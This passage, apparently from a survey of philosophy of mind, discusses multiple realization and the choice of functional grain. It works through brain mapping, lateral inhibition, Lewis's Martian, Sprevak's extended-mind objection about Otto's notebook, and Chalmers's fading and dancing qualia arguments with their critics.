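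Later researchers relied more directly on function. In 1991 Daniel Felleman and David van Essen distinguished 32 visual areas in the macaque monkey, mostly within three of Brodmann's areas. The look of the tissue helped them identify only a minority of the 32. About half have an orderly map of the visual field, and patterns of connection helped identify nearly all 32. Felleman and van Essen studied monkeys on the assumption that the results would apply to people.

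Bechtel and Mundale find the same assumption in studies of brain damage. Paul Broca's patient "Tan" could say only that syllable and had damage to the left frontal lobe, and researchers concluded that this region serves speech in other people too. In brain imaging, researchers fit each person's scan to common coordinates and average the results across people. If different people used very different regions for the same task, the averages would show little.

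Brodmann's comparison of 55 species is good evidence that mammals' brains are alike at a useful level of detail, but it did not include a mollusc. In *Testing Multiple Readability*, Sungsu Kim objects to relying on structures inherited from a common ancestor. Two mammals may use similar tissue for a task only because they inherited it, even if different tissue would have worked as well. Testing whether a mental function requires a particular kind of brain therefore calls for comparing traits that evolved independently. Putnam's remark about octopus eyes was evidence of this kind, but it favoured his opponents. Aizawa (2009), in *Neuroscience and multiple realization*, also disputes the claim that brain mapping counts against multiple realization.

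Using functional criteria also weakens the evidence. If researchers draw the borders of an area partly by what it does, it is less surprising that areas with the same name do the same thing. Bechtel and Mundale welcome this dependence on function. They say that even if mental states were identified with activity in brain areas, functional descriptions would still matter as much, since nobody could identify the areas without them.

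### The identity theorist's choice of grain

The argument also bears on the identity theory, whatever its force against Putnam. Since no two brains match exactly, the theory's brain types have to be coarse, and identity theorists then have to settle which systems belong to each type, as functionalists do. Brodmann's areas cannot define a type that includes the octopus, because they are regions of the cerebral cortex, which the octopus lacks. A type that covers both humans and octopuses would have to be defined as something like "activity in nerve cells that respond to injury and that cause withdrawal and learning". Apart from the words "nerve cells", this definition describes a causal role. An identity theorist who makes brain types coarse enough to include the octopus therefore moves towards functionalism.

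The words "nerve cells" still exclude a silicon system that a purely functional description would admit, so the two theories disagree about which systems have minds even when they are equally coarse. The collapse argument compares them at the finest level of detail, where a description of the role is supposed to fit only brains, and its conclusion doesn't carry over to coarser levels.

Bechtel and Mundale also limit their conclusion to organic life. Figdor follows a common usage in which multiple *realization* refers to actual cases and multiple *realizability* to possible ones. Bechtel and Mundale's evidence is about actual cases, so it does not rule out a possible android that is hungry without any such brain activity.

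### Is a coarse kind still a physical kind?

Hemmo and Shenker, in *Why Functionalism Is a Form of ‘Token-Dualism’*, argue that functional and physical kinds must coincide, however coarsely anyone describes them. They model their argument on statistical mechanics, which explains the behaviour of gases and other large systems in terms of their particles. In classical physics, a *microstate* specifies the exact position and velocity of every particle. A partial description of the microstate picks out what they call an *aspect* of it.

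Hemmo and Shenker's main example is temperature, which in a simple gas is the average kinetic energy of the molecules. Suppose a toy gas has three molecules. Their kinetic energies might be 1, 2 and 3 units, or 2, 2 and 2, or 0, 1 and 5. These are different microstates, but the average energy is 2 in each. The average contains less information than the full list, but it is still a physical fact about the gas. Similarly, Hemmo and Shenker claim, a psychologist who groups people's brain states together is leaving out physical detail, not describing something in addition to it.

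They then imagine a human and an octopus in exactly the same kind of pain, and ask what fact makes both of them, but not other things, count as being in that kind of pain. They consider three answers.

- Their microstates share a physical aspect. Pain is then that aspect, as the identity theory requires.
- They share no relevant physical aspect, and something outside them does the grouping. This is how Hemmo and Shenker explain money. Strings of wampum (shell beads) and dollar bills may have nothing physical in common that a chair lacks, but people's brains respond to both as money. Pain can't work like this, because whether someone is in pain doesn't depend on an outside observer.
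- They share no relevant physical aspect, and nothing outside them does the grouping. Each must then contain some non-physical fact that makes it a case of pain.

Hemmo and Shenker conclude that functionalists must accept either the identity theory or a form of dualism. They argue that saying the human and the octopus share a functional role doesn't help, because a role is a set of physical histories, and one can again ask what those histories have in common.

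The argument depends on what counts as an aspect. Hemmo and Shenker say that a microstate has infinitely many aspects, each of them a function of the complete microstate. "Being in one of these human states or one of those octopus states" is then an aspect too, since the complete microstate settles whether it applies. But Putnam dismissed this sort of list, and if lists are allowed, any two physical systems share an aspect and the identity theory becomes too easy to defend. If only some aspects count, Hemmo and Shenker need to say which. A functionalist can then reply that the human and the octopus share a causal pattern, which is fixed by their physical make-up and the laws of nature alone. The laws matter because a role includes what a system would do in circumstances that never arise, like the unused squares in the table for the drinks machine.

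Even if Hemmo and Shenker are right, the shared aspect need not belong only to brains. A brain and a silicon chip might share the aspect that is pain, just as helium and argon can have the same average kinetic energy. Functional kinds would then be physical kinds at every level of detail, and functionalists could still attribute minds to machines. Functionalism would become an identity theory, but not the *mind-brain* identity theory, which needs a physical kind that only brains can have.

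### Lateral inhibition in three retinas

In *The functional unity of special science kinds*, Weiskopf defends multiple realization with an example from early vision. In many visual systems, a receptor that receives a lot of light dampens the signals from its neighbours. This process, called *lateral inhibition*, sharpens edges.

To see its effect, suppose that each receptor in a row sends a signal equal to the light it receives minus one fifth of the combined light on its two neighbours. The light is dim at one end, rises steadily in the middle and is bright at the other end. It stays constant beyond the receptors shown.

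| Receptor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Signal | 6 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 18 | 26 | 24 | 24 |

Receptor 3 gets as much light as receptors 1 and 2 but sends a weaker signal, because one of its neighbours gets more light. Receptor 6 sends a stronger signal than receptors 7 and 8, because one of its neighbours gets less light. An animal with such an eye would see a dark stripe where the gradient begins and a bright stripe where it ends, although the light contains neither. These stripes are called *Mach bands* after Ernst Mach, who studied them. Weiskopf reports that horseshoe crabs, cats and primates all perceive them.

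The mechanisms that produce the inhibition differ a good deal. Engineers have also built lateral inhibition into silicon retinas, whose electrical responses resemble those of living retinas.

| | Horseshoe crab | Mammal | Silicon retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement | A near-random tangle of fibres joining about 1,000 units | Distinct layers with highly specific connections | A simple sheet of hard-wired circuits |
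| Source of inhibition | Side branches of the cells that carry the signal to the brain | Separate "horizontal" cells, coupled to one another electrically | Circuit components |
| Chemical transmitter | Histamine | GABA | None |

A drug that blocks transmitter release would have no effect on the chip, and nobody would expect the crab's mechanism to work in a mammal's eye. Even within one person, the cells that produce lateral inhibition for touch differ in shape and physiology from those that produce it in the retina.

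Critics of multiple realization have set stricter tests for when two mechanisms count as different. Lawrence Shapiro compares two spring-driven watches, one slow and one fast because their springs differ slightly in length. The difference affects only how they keep time, so he counts them as one kind of mechanism and a digital watch as another. Thomas Polger similarly requires the mechanisms to differ more than the functions they perform. He applies this test to ferrets that researchers had rewired so that signals from the eyes went to what would normally become the auditory cortex. The ferrets learned to see, though less well than usual. Polger argues, however, that the rewired region had come to work just like ordinary visual cortex. Weiskopf argues that the retinas pass these tests because they differ in many ways unrelated to the exact strength or shape of the inhibition.

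Weiskopf acknowledges that lateral inhibition may not fully explain Mach bands, but he points out that the inhibition itself would still have several realizations. The example is also limited because lateral inhibition is an early step in vision, not an experience like pain.

Weiskopf also answers the charge of mismatched grains. To explain why an animal sees Mach bands at all, it is enough to say that its eye uses lateral inhibition, and both descriptions are coarse. To explain why the bands have a particular width, we need the exact form of inhibition in that species, and both descriptions are fine. But someone might also ask how eyes produce lateral inhibition. Researchers regularly answer such questions by listing possible mechanisms and then eliminating candidates by experiment. It is reasonable here to match one coarse function with many detailed mechanisms, so a mismatch of grain need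 not be a mistake.

Bechtel and Mundale could reply that "lateral inhibition" is a neural type as coarse as the psychological one. But silicon chips also have lateral inhibition, so a type that covers all three retinas groups them by what they do, and a functionalist would readily accept it.

### Can grains match at all?

The advice to use the same grain on both sides assumes that people can tell when a description of a mind and a description of a brain are equally fine. In the blog post *What is “the grain problem”?*, Aizawa (2007) asks how they can tell. On the psychological side there is a clear series, from pain to vertebrate pain, mammalian pain, human pain and one man's pain at noon on a certain day, in which each item is a kind of the one before. Aizawa cannot find a matching series for the brain. The brain, the visual cortex and one area within it also form a series, but each is a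 *part* of the one before, not a kind of it.

In the discussion below the post, Pete Mandik proposes a series for vision that does consist of kinds. Seeing corresponds to neural processing beyond the retina, identifying an object by sight corresponds to such processing in one visual pathway, and identifying it by colour corresponds to processing in one area of that pathway. Aizawa accepts that this makes some sense but replies that it doesn't extend across species. Bechtel and Mundale need a neural grain coarse enough to group humans with octopuses, another fine enough to pick out one man's hunger at one moment, and a brain type to match every psychological type in between.

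John Zerilli argues that Bechtel and Mundale's advice to compare minds and brains at the same grain is impossible to follow as they state it, and that it misleadingly suggests that anyone who did follow it would almost certainly find mind-brain identities. The difficulty lies in what "the same grain" could mean. The description "hungry for crab" neither adds distinctions to a description of nerve cells nor removes any, so neither description is finer. If we say that grains match when the types correspond one to one, the claim that matched grains produce identities becomes true by definition, and we learn nothing about octopuses from it.

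Zerilli thinks the debate needs a principled way of deciding which differences between particular cases matter, and he reads Shapiro as trying to provide one. Shapiro counts only differences that affect how a thing performs its function. A winged corkscrew and a waiter's corkscrew, for example, both remove corks, but by different means. According to Shapiro, if two realizers differ in this way, they belong to different kinds, and there is no single kind with two realizations. If they don't, there is only one realization. Weiskopf accepts that the realizers belong to different kinds but denies that this prevents them from also sharing a broader one. The crab's eye and the cat's eye work differently, but there are still discoveries to make about what both do.

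### Pain for humans, pain for Martians

In 1969 Lewis proposed that pain is identical to a physical state only relative to a kind of creature, so an identity theorist doesn't need to find a brain state that humans and octopuses share. In 1980 he tested his view on two invented characters. A Martian feels pain and reacts to it much as we do, but has a hydraulic mind, and in Martians the inflation of cavities in the feet fills the pain role. A human madman has the brain state that fills the pain role in other people, but it makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, and he has no wish to be rid of it. Lewis wanted a theory on which both are in pain, which neither simple functionalism nor a simple identity theory provides, since the first leaves out the madman and the second leaves out the Martian.

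Lewis's solution is that someone is in pain if they are in the state that fills the pain role in the appropriate population. *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011) lists the four considerations Lewis used to decide which population is appropriate.

| The appropriate population... | Ordinary human | Martian | Madman |
|---|---|---|---|
| is ours, since "pain" is our word | yes | no | yes |
| includes the individual | yes | yes | yes |
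| is one in which the individual is not exceptional | yes | yes | no |
| is a natural kind, such as a species | yes | yes | yes |

The Martian and the madman each satisfy three of the four, which Lewis thought was enough. The drawback is that whether someone is in pain then depends partly on other creatures. If nearly all ordinary humans died and the survivors were people in whom a different state fills the pain role, the state that counts as pain could change, and the madman's pain could end without any change in his brain.

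Jaegwon Kim made a similar suggestion in 1972. Berent Enç argued in 1983 that psychological terms, properly understood, are specifically about human psychology. According to Polger and Shapiro's *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, Enç also thought that psychology and neurophysiology influence each other so much as they develop that their terms are virtually certain to end up applying to the same things. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science attributes a different objection to the same three philosophers, that supposedly varied realizers may share a physical property. If so, there would be less need to make identities relative to a species.

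If mental states are identified with brain states only relative to a species, the octopus is no longer a counterexample. But human brains also differ from one another, so a theorist still has to choose a level of detail by saying which differences to ignore. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that one individual might realize the same mental state in different ways at different times. If that happened often, an identity would have to be relative to a person at a time, and only the functional role would make today's pain and last year's both pain.

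### Where Polger and Shapiro stand

Despite these objections, most philosophers still regard multiple realization as obvious, and Polger and Shapiro suspect that they do so because of an analogy with computers. The same word processor can run on very different hardware, and if thinking is computing, it seems that the same thoughts could too. Polger and Shapiro consider this the most promising argument for multiple realization, because computational descriptions contain the least information about what a system is made of. A functionalist who defined pain by its evolutionary purpose would have to mention how pain evolved in a particular lineage, and could hardly do so without mentioning the bodies in which it evolved.

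Polger and Shapiro doubt the analogy. One can describe digestion as a function from undigested food to digested food, but nobody concludes that stomachs are computers. Neuroscientists often use "computation" loosely, for whatever internal processes explain thought, and Polger and Shapiro cite Rosa Cao's view that this usage has little bearing on whether cognition is computation. They add that even if brains do compute, one would need a further argument to show that the brain's kind of computing has several realizations.

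They conclude only that philosophers can't take the argument from multiple realization for granted, not that the identity theory is true. But this does affect functionalists who want to stop at a computational description and ignore finer detail. Such a description may fit both a brain and a machine because both compute in the same way, or only because it is a useful model of each. To justify stopping at that level, a functionalist has to show that the brain's computing is what makes it a mind.

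## The Martian and the notebook: whether a description that admits aliens admits too much

Functionalists who describe the mind fairly coarsely often do so because a finer description would deny minds to creatures built differently from us. In 2009 the philosopher Mark Sprevak argued that a description coarse enough to fit an alien also fits a person together with a notebook or a program on a desktop computer, so the notebook and the program would count as parts of the person's mind. He considered this absurd and took it as evidence against functionalism.

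### Otto and Inga

The notebook comes from "The Extended Mind", a 1998 paper by Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address, and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. On their view, his belief is partly realized by ink on paper.

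Clark and Chalmers rely on what philosophers now call the *parity principle*. Under this principle, something outside the head is cognitive if it does a job that we would readily call cognitive inside the head. They count the entries in Otto's notebook as beliefs because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can get at the information easily, and trusts what he finds without checking it. They don't count every sentence within reach as a belief. According to Wadham's *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind*, Clark later based the argument explicitly on the common-sense functionalism of Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson, who had defended functionalism against the nation of China thought experiment.

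### From the Martian to the notebook

Sprevak treats grain as something functionalists can adjust. He decides how coarse it must be by appealing to the *Martian intuition* that a creature could have mental states even if its physical and biological make-up differed from ours. Wheeler (2010), in *In Defense of Extended Functionalism*, quotes Sprevak's fuller description of such a creature. It might have green slime instead of neurons, its pain might fade at a different rate, it might learn and react at different speeds, and its memory and perception might be connected slightly differently. Lewis's Martian differed from us in what fills the role of pain, but Sprevak's also differs in the details of the roles.

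The argument then runs as follows.

1. A creature could have a mind even though its body and the details of its psychology differed from ours.
2. Functionalists must therefore set the grain coarsely enough for such creatures to qualify.
3. Take any process in which a person uses an external object. A Martian could have a process in its head that is functionally the same.
4. That process would be part of the Martian's mind.
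5. Whether a process is mental doesn't depend on where it takes place. (This is the parity principle.)
6. So the external object is part of the person's mind.

Sprevak first applies this to Otto. He imagines a Martian that stores information as ink marks inside its head and makes new marks when it learns something. If those marks are beliefs, and Otto's notebook plays the same role at the chosen grain, then the notebook contains beliefs too. Drayson (2010), in *Extended cognition and the metaphysics of mind*, emphasizes that this conclusion is about the actual world, so what functionalists accept about an imaginary Martian commits them to a claim about real people with notebooks.

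Clark and Chalmers could welcome that result. The radical conclusion comes from the third and fourth steps, which apply to *any* external process. A Martian's memory might work like a library or the internet, in which case anyone who uses a library or the internet has an equally extensive memory. Sprevak also imagines that his desktop computer contains a program that calculates Mayan calendar dates for the next 5,000 years, which he has never run and doesn't know is there. A Martian might be born with the same algorithm in its head, as a by-product of its genes, and never use it. If that algorithm is part of the Martian's mind, then the program is part of Sprevak's mind.

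Clark and Chalmers would want to exclude the program because Sprevak never relies on it. He responds by imagining three more Martians. One has memories that are seldom available, another runs a quick plausibility check on everything it recalls, and a third finds its memories hard to reach. He thinks all three would still have beliefs. Parts of the human mind also fail the tests that Otto's notebook passes. The visual system contains information about eye position that nobody can consult directly, and people don't automatically believe what they imagine.

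### Is there no grain in between?

If Sprevak is right, his argument supports the collapse argument's premise that no intermediate grain is a stopping point. When the ink-mark Martian and Otto with his notebook match at some grain, no description at that grain can include one and exclude the other. A finer description might separate them, but one could then imagine another Martian that matched Otto and his notebook at the finer grain too. A functionalist who wants to exclude every case like Otto's would seem to have to keep adding detail until the description excluded every Martian as well.

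The notebook is a different kind of test from the nation of China. Otto obviously has a mind, so a theory that counts his notebook as part of it attributes too many mental states to him, rather than attributing a mind to something mindless.

Robert Rupert had already proposed a description fine enough to exclude the notebook. Psychologists have found a *generation effect* in human memory: people remember pairs of words better if they make up their own connection between the words. Someone who looks up the pairs in a notebook, where an experimenter has written the connecting sentences, gets no such benefit. If a functionalist defines human memory partly by effects like this one, such a notebook is not memory.

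The same definition excludes a Martian whose memory lacks the generation effect, and Sprevak would say that its grain is therefore too fine. But it includes a slime-brained Martian whose memory has the effect. Rupert (2013), in *Memory, Natural Kinds, and Cognitive Extension*, observes that even quite detailed psychological roles can have several realizations. A person can locate a sound by using the distance between two ears, and a robot can do the same with the distance between two sound receptors. A functionalist who specifies roles in no more detail than this is chauvinistic about aliens with an unfamiliar psychology but can still attribute minds to systems that are nothing like brains. Functionalism at this grain has not become the identity theory, since it doesn't even attribute minds to all the same systems.

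Drayson defends this choice on behalf of psychofunctionalists. They want to capture generalizations about human psychology, so their definitions need not fit Martians, and they can reject Sprevak's second step. She adds that the 1998 paper contains two arguments. The first concerns people who play a game like Tetris and must judge whether a shape will fit a gap. They can rotate the shape in their heads or press a button to rotate it on the screen. Whether the rotation on the screen is a cognitive *process* depends on the best scientific explanation of what the players do, which requires no view about Martians. The second argument concerns Otto's belief, a mental *state* that common sense recognizes. Drayson thinks Sprevak's objection affects only this argument, because common-sense functionalists do have to accommodate Martians. Psychofunctionalists escape the objection but remain exposed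 to Block's charge of chauvinism.

However, a finer grain does not automatically keep the mind inside the head. Wheeler imagines a mobile device that runs an artificial neural network. A fine-grained description of the network might specify how each unit responds to its inputs, yet the device could still be outside the user's body. Someone could also design an external store that showed the generation effect. But the more closely such a device matched human memory and the more fully it worked with its user's other abilities, the less absurd it would be to call it part of the user's mind. Intuitions about the nation of China weaken similarly when the citizens simulate individual neurons.

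### Not everything in a Martian's head is part of its mind

Wheeler accepts that minds can extend beyond the head, and he thinks a fairly coarse functionalism helps to show it. But he doesn't accept that the calendar program is part of anyone's mind, because he rejects Sprevak's fourth step. A creature unlike us could plausibly have a mind, but it doesn't follow that every process in its head would belong to that mind. Human heads also contain processes that merely regulate breathing or digestion. Under the parity principle, a change of location alone can't make a process cognitive, so a program that is not cognitive on a desk should not become cognitive inside a Martian.

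Wheeler also explains why the example is persuasive. People who consider the desktop program first imagine isolated software that they could easily delete, but if they consider the Martian first, they imagine a functionally different arrangement, in which the process evolved or developed together with the Martian's memory, perception and reasoning. Drayson concludes that if the Martian's algorithm is closely integrated with its other abilities, the desktop program is not functionally equivalent to it, and the parity principle doesn't apply. If engineers integrated the desktop program just as closely with its owner's thinking, it would no longer be obvious that the program was outside the owner's mind. This seems a good answer to the calendar example, which depends on leaving the details vague.

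But Wheeler now needs to explain what makes a process cognitive without mentioning where it is located. He acknowledges this and expects the explanation to come from science, whereas Clark would rely on common sense. Walter (2010), in *Cognitive extension*, argues that the whole dispute depends on such an explanation, because functionalism cannot show that minds extend into the world without it and is not needed once we have it. A functionalist who says that cognitive processes are "integrated" must also say how closely a process must be integrated with others, and in what respects, which is again a choice of grain.

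Wheeler gives a reason for keeping that grain coarse for memory. Suppose psychologists met a person whose memory worked well but did not show the generation effect. They would study this as an unusual form of memory, not conclude that the person had none. Wheeler infers that they already use a general notion of memory, which could apply to Martians and notebooks too. Rupert replies that psychologists may use the word for convenience even if it doesn't name a single scientific kind. Human memory systems differ greatly, and he thinks that, apart from the behaviour they help to explain, they share only some change in the strength of associations. Such changes also occur in perception and after brain damage. If he is right, there is no general scientific kind called "memory" that covers both Otto's case and a Martian's.

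### Lacking one feature and lacking all of them

Wadham denies that common-sense functionalism has the implications that Clark and Sprevak draw from it. Clark's opponents list differences between Otto's notebook and ordinary memory. Clark answers each difference with an imaginary creature that lacks the feature in question but still seems to remember. Four of these exchanges look like this:

| | Recalled without using the senses | Has meaning without relying on linguistic convention | Stays attached to the rest of the system | Recalls the latest items on a list best |
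|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that sees its memories on a display | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Martian that stores images of written text | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Creature with detachable brain parts | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Martian with an even memory for lists | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Otto with his notebook | no | no | no | no |

The first four cases show that no single feature is necessary, but not that something could lack all four and still be a memory. Wadham compares drawing that further conclusion to arguing that a drumstick is a pen. A pen may be out of ink, so being able to write is not essential, and every other feature of pens has exceptions too. But a drumstick has too few of those features to be a pen. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson use the same comparison to explain their view that a mental state need only have enough of the features that common sense associates with it,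 and that how many are enough may be vague.

Sprevak makes the same mistake when he uses one Martian at a time to dismiss Clark and Chalmers's conditions for a notebook. Clark can't defend himself by saying that his conditions matter only in combination, unless he lets his opponents say the same about theirs. A functionalist can therefore admit all these Martians without admitting the notebook. Wadham gives up precision, because we can't tell from common sense where the borderline is. His argument also leaves open whether Otto has the belief.

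The ink-mark Martian is harder to answer in this way if it is meant to match Otto and his notebook completely, not just to lack one or two typical features. Wadham notes that Clark's creatures are not complete matches. For a complete match, a common-sense functionalist would have to doubt that the Martian's marks are beliefs. That seems acceptable, because the Martian would have to find the right page inside itself and read it, and until then it would be no better informed than Otto is with his notebook closed. The Martian intuition requires only that *some* creatures unlike us have minds, not that this one has beliefs stored in ink.

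### Whose belief, and what kind of state?

One could accept that the notebook realizes a belief but deny that the belief is Otto's. Miyazono (2016) says in *Does Functionalism Entail Extended Mind?* that the belief belongs to the larger system made up of Otto and the notebook. He takes the idea from the debate over John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces Chinese sentences by following a rulebook. Many philosophers replied to Searle that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system, including the book, does.

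Miyazono applies this to another of Sprevak's examples, in which a man called Mark picks up a book containing the sentence "Alpha Centauri A is bigger than the sun". Functionalism seems to imply that Mark believes the sentence as soon as he picks up the book. On Miyazono's view, only the system of Mark and the book believes it. This blocks Sprevak's last step, from the claim that the object realizes a mental state to the claim that the state belongs to the person. But it implies that there is a new believer whenever someone picks up a book. Miyazono thinks this is no more absurd than saying that the Chinese room understands Chinese, but the comparison won't help with readers who find that absurd too. It also does little for a functionalist worried about liberalism, because the extra belief still exists, even if it belongs to the system and not to Mark.

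Nicholas Shea's 2020 chapter *Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians* draws a more useful distinction, between what makes something a psychological state at all and what makes it a state of a particular type, such as belief. Functionalists have to explain both, and the two explanations may need different levels of detail. A coarse description could allow both humans and Martians to have psychological states, while a finer one could define human belief partly by its relations to consciousness or deliberate judgement. Martians would have their own types of state, defined by how those states relate to one another.

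On this view, the ink marks in the Martian's head are psychological states because of how they interact with the rest of the Martian's psychology. The ink in Otto's notebook doesn't interact with any Martian states, and it may not have the right relations to Otto's other states to count as a human belief. Shea therefore rejects the assumption that admitting Martians forces functionalists to describe human belief coarsely, which Sprevak's second step relies on. A detailed account of human belief can exclude the notebook without denying that Martians have minds.

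The disadvantage is that a human and a Martian may never share a belief in the strict sense, however similarly they behave. Lewis made pain relative to a population to say that Martians have it too, but he let only its physical realizer vary and kept the role the same. Here the role itself varies, so role functionalists lose part of what they wanted from multiple realizability. They also still need the coarse description of what makes a state psychological at all, and it has to fit Martians whose particular states are unlike ours without also fitting the economy of Bolivia.

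## The silicon neuron: choosing the detail that fixes behaviour

David Chalmers has proposed the best-known point at which to stop adding functional detail. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), he defends the *principle of organizational invariance*. If a system has conscious experiences, then any system with the same functional organization, described in enough detail, has experiences that feel exactly the same. The description has enough detail when it determines what the system can and would do, and Chalmers thinks further detail about chemistry or atoms makes no difference to experience. If he is right, the collapse argument's third premise is false, because there is eventually no reason to add more detail.

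Chalmers specifies an organization by giving the number of components, the number of possible states for each, and rules for how each component's next state depends on the inputs and on the previous states of all the components. The rules also cover outputs. The specification omits what the components are and what their states are like, so it remains abstract however detailed it becomes.

A brain has many organizations in this sense. We could describe it as two hemispheres with a few states each, but that would not settle whether the person accepts a cup of tea. Chalmers requires "a level of organization fine enough to determine the behavioral capacities and dispositions" of the system. "Fine enough" sets a minimum, so a more detailed level also qualifies. "Determine" means that the organization, the current states and the inputs together settle the behaviour. "Capacities and dispositions"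 extends this to situations that never arise, like the unused squares in the drinks machine's table. Behaviour is only a guide to the right level of detail, and the two systems must then have the same inner organization at that level.

They must also be in corresponding states. Chalmers's sleeping twin might have the same components and rules as Chalmers but isn't having the same experiences. The rules allow each of them a range of experiences, and their current states determine which ones they are having.

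Chalmers thinks a neuron-by-neuron description of the brain is probably fine enough to fix behaviour, though he allows that a coarser one might be too.

### Replacing a brain cell by cell

His argument for the principle adapts an older thought experiment. Pylyshyn (1980), in *The ‘causal power’ of machines*, used a version of it against Searle, who held that a system can't mean anything by its words unless it has the causal powers of a brain. Suppose chips gradually replace your brain cells, each with the same input-output function as the cell it replaces. Pylyshyn argued that if Searle is right, you would probably go on talking just as you do now but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. Pylyshyn found this astonishing and challenged Searle to say at which level the material matters, whether cell assemblies, neurons, proteins or atoms, because a machine made of the "wrong" stuff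 could simulate any of them.

Searle could have accepted the astonishing result. Chalmers tries to show what is wrong with accepting it, and he applies the case to experience instead of meaning.

In Chalmers's version, the first chip replaces a single neuron. Tiny transducers convert the electrical and chemical signals that reach it into digital ones, and convert its results back. When a second chip replaces a neighbouring neuron, the two chips can communicate without transducers between them. As the silicon regions grow, biochemistry remains only at their edges, until none is left. If glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell, turn out to matter, chips replace them as well. The final system, which Chalmers calls Robot, has his neural organization and would do whatever he would do.

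Tiny people could replace the neurons as well as chips could, and the series would then end with something like the neuron-by-neuron nation of China. Fewer and fewer people could do the work, until one person did all of it from written records. Chalmers accepts that both systems would have experiences, although the people running them would not share them. He gives little weight to the intuition that a crowd can't be conscious, since it is just as hard to see how a hundred billion neurons could be. So he doesn't offer his level of detail as a way to exclude the crowd.

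### Fading and dancing qualia

Suppose, then, that Robot has no experiences at all. Chalmers is at a basketball game, with a roaring crowd and players in bright red and yellow, and Robot is in the same situation. The *fading qualia* argument is about what happens to experience in the cases between Chalmers and Robot.

1. Somewhere in the series from Chalmers to Robot, experience disappears, either suddenly or gradually.
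2. If it disappears suddenly, replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules within it, wipes out a whole field of vivid experience. No known law of nature contains a jump like that.
3. If it disappears gradually, someone in the middle, whom Chalmers calls Joe, has faint experiences. Joe sees a tepid pink where Chalmers sees bright red.
4. Joe has the same organization as Chalmers, so he still says that the red is bright, and his thinking works just as it would if he believed it.
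5. Joe is therefore conscious and rational but badly wrong about almost everything he is experiencing.
6. This is very implausible, so experience probably doesn't fade, and Robot is conscious after all.

Searle had suggested that someone in Joe's position might know he was going blind and listen in horror as his own voice reported a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in Joe could correspond to this horror or to any new belief, because his remaining neurons work as they always did and the chips do what the neurons they replaced did.

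The argument supports the claim that Robot has experiences, but they might still differ from Chalmers's, a possibility that the *dancing qualia* argument addresses. Suppose Robot sees blue where Chalmers sees red, and take the brains in the series in steps of 10 per cent more chips. Ten unnoticeable changes could not turn red into blue, so two neighbouring brains must have noticeably different experiences, although at most a tenth of their parts differ. Now suppose a silicon copy of that tenth sits beside the original, with a switch that puts one or the other in control. Each flip of the switch would change the colour that the person sees when looking at an apple. But the rest of the brain receives the same signals either way, so the person would notice nothing, even while staring at the apple.

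Chalmers then applies this to ordinary brains, whose molecules constantly change while the neurons go on doing their jobs. If experience depended on such details, the colours we experience might be changing back and forth now without our being able to tell. He sees no principled reason why a switch to silicon should affect experience if these everyday changes do not, and concludes that the only principled place to draw a line is at the functional level. This is his most direct argument for choosing that level of detail. But someone who thinks that experience requires living nerve cells has a reason to treat the switch differently, because it replaces those cells instead of just changing the molecules in them.

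### Is Joe a reliable witness?

Chalmers offers both as plausibility arguments, not proofs, and both assume that conscious, rational beings are generally right about their own experience. Eric Schwitzgebel's *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024) denies that the argument's intended audience should grant this about Joe. These readers doubt that Robot is conscious, and they already refuse to take Robot's word for it. A system that differs from Robot by one neuron gives the same reports, so they should distrust those too. Chalmers starts at his own end of the series and extends his trust towards the middle, but a doubter can start at Robot's end and extend distrust in the same way, and the case itself gives no reason to prefer either approach.

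Schwitzgebel also explains why Joe might be mistaken. Suppose introspection works by sending queries to other parts of the brain, such as whether the visual areas are producing an experience of red. Chips that replaced the visual areas would send back the usual signal whether or not there was any such experience. Similarly, someone with excellent eyesight would call a red tree green if a device in front of the tree turned all the red light green. Schwitzgebel admits that real introspection is much less tidy, but his explanation requires only that introspection depend on signals that the chips reproduce.

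Chalmers can reply that his assumption concerns only conscious beings, so Joe's errors would count against it but Robot's don't. He also says that people who deny their own blindness have impaired reasoning, and that Joe does not. Block has answered that Joe's introspection is misfiring, and that Chalmers begs the question if he infers from Joe's normal organization that nothing is wrong with him (reported in Mogensen 2025, *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*). The complaint is fair, because Joe's introspection works if its job is to produce the usual judgement, but may not if its job is to produce a true one.

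Mogensen's own objection does not challenge Chalmers's assumption. Suppose that an experience is a pattern of activity across the whole brain, and that it has to be *brain* activity. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is still the activity of a brain. Mogensen compares this to replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, bit by bit. At some stage it is indeterminate whether there is a bronze of Aristotle, but there is never a bronze of anyone else. Similarly, halfway through the series it is indeterminate whether Joe has the vivid experience of the game, but he definitely has no other. So nobody in the series definitely has a dim experience and mistakes it for a vivid one.

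Some philosophers think that every vague word has a sharp boundary that we can't locate, which would mean that the vivid experience vanishes at a single step. Mogensen tries to make this seem less strange by imagining a writer who repeatedly copies out a sentence about someone's bright yellow socks, pressing less hard on the pencil each time. The writing grows fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until there is no longer a sentence on the page.

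The objection has two controversial premises. One is that consciousness has borderline cases, which Chalmers doubts. The other is *holism*, the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to the whole. Mogensen needs holism because the chips might replace all the visual neurons first. Without holism, Joe would then hear the crowd and see nothing while insisting that he saw the game, so he would again be rational but badly wrong about his experience. Chalmers himself accepts holism, with some reservations. One reason to reject it is Victor Lamme's theory that activity within a small region at the back of the brain can be enough for a visual experience. But people may be unable to report such an experience, so Lamme's theory also undermines the assumption that people are generally right about their experiences.

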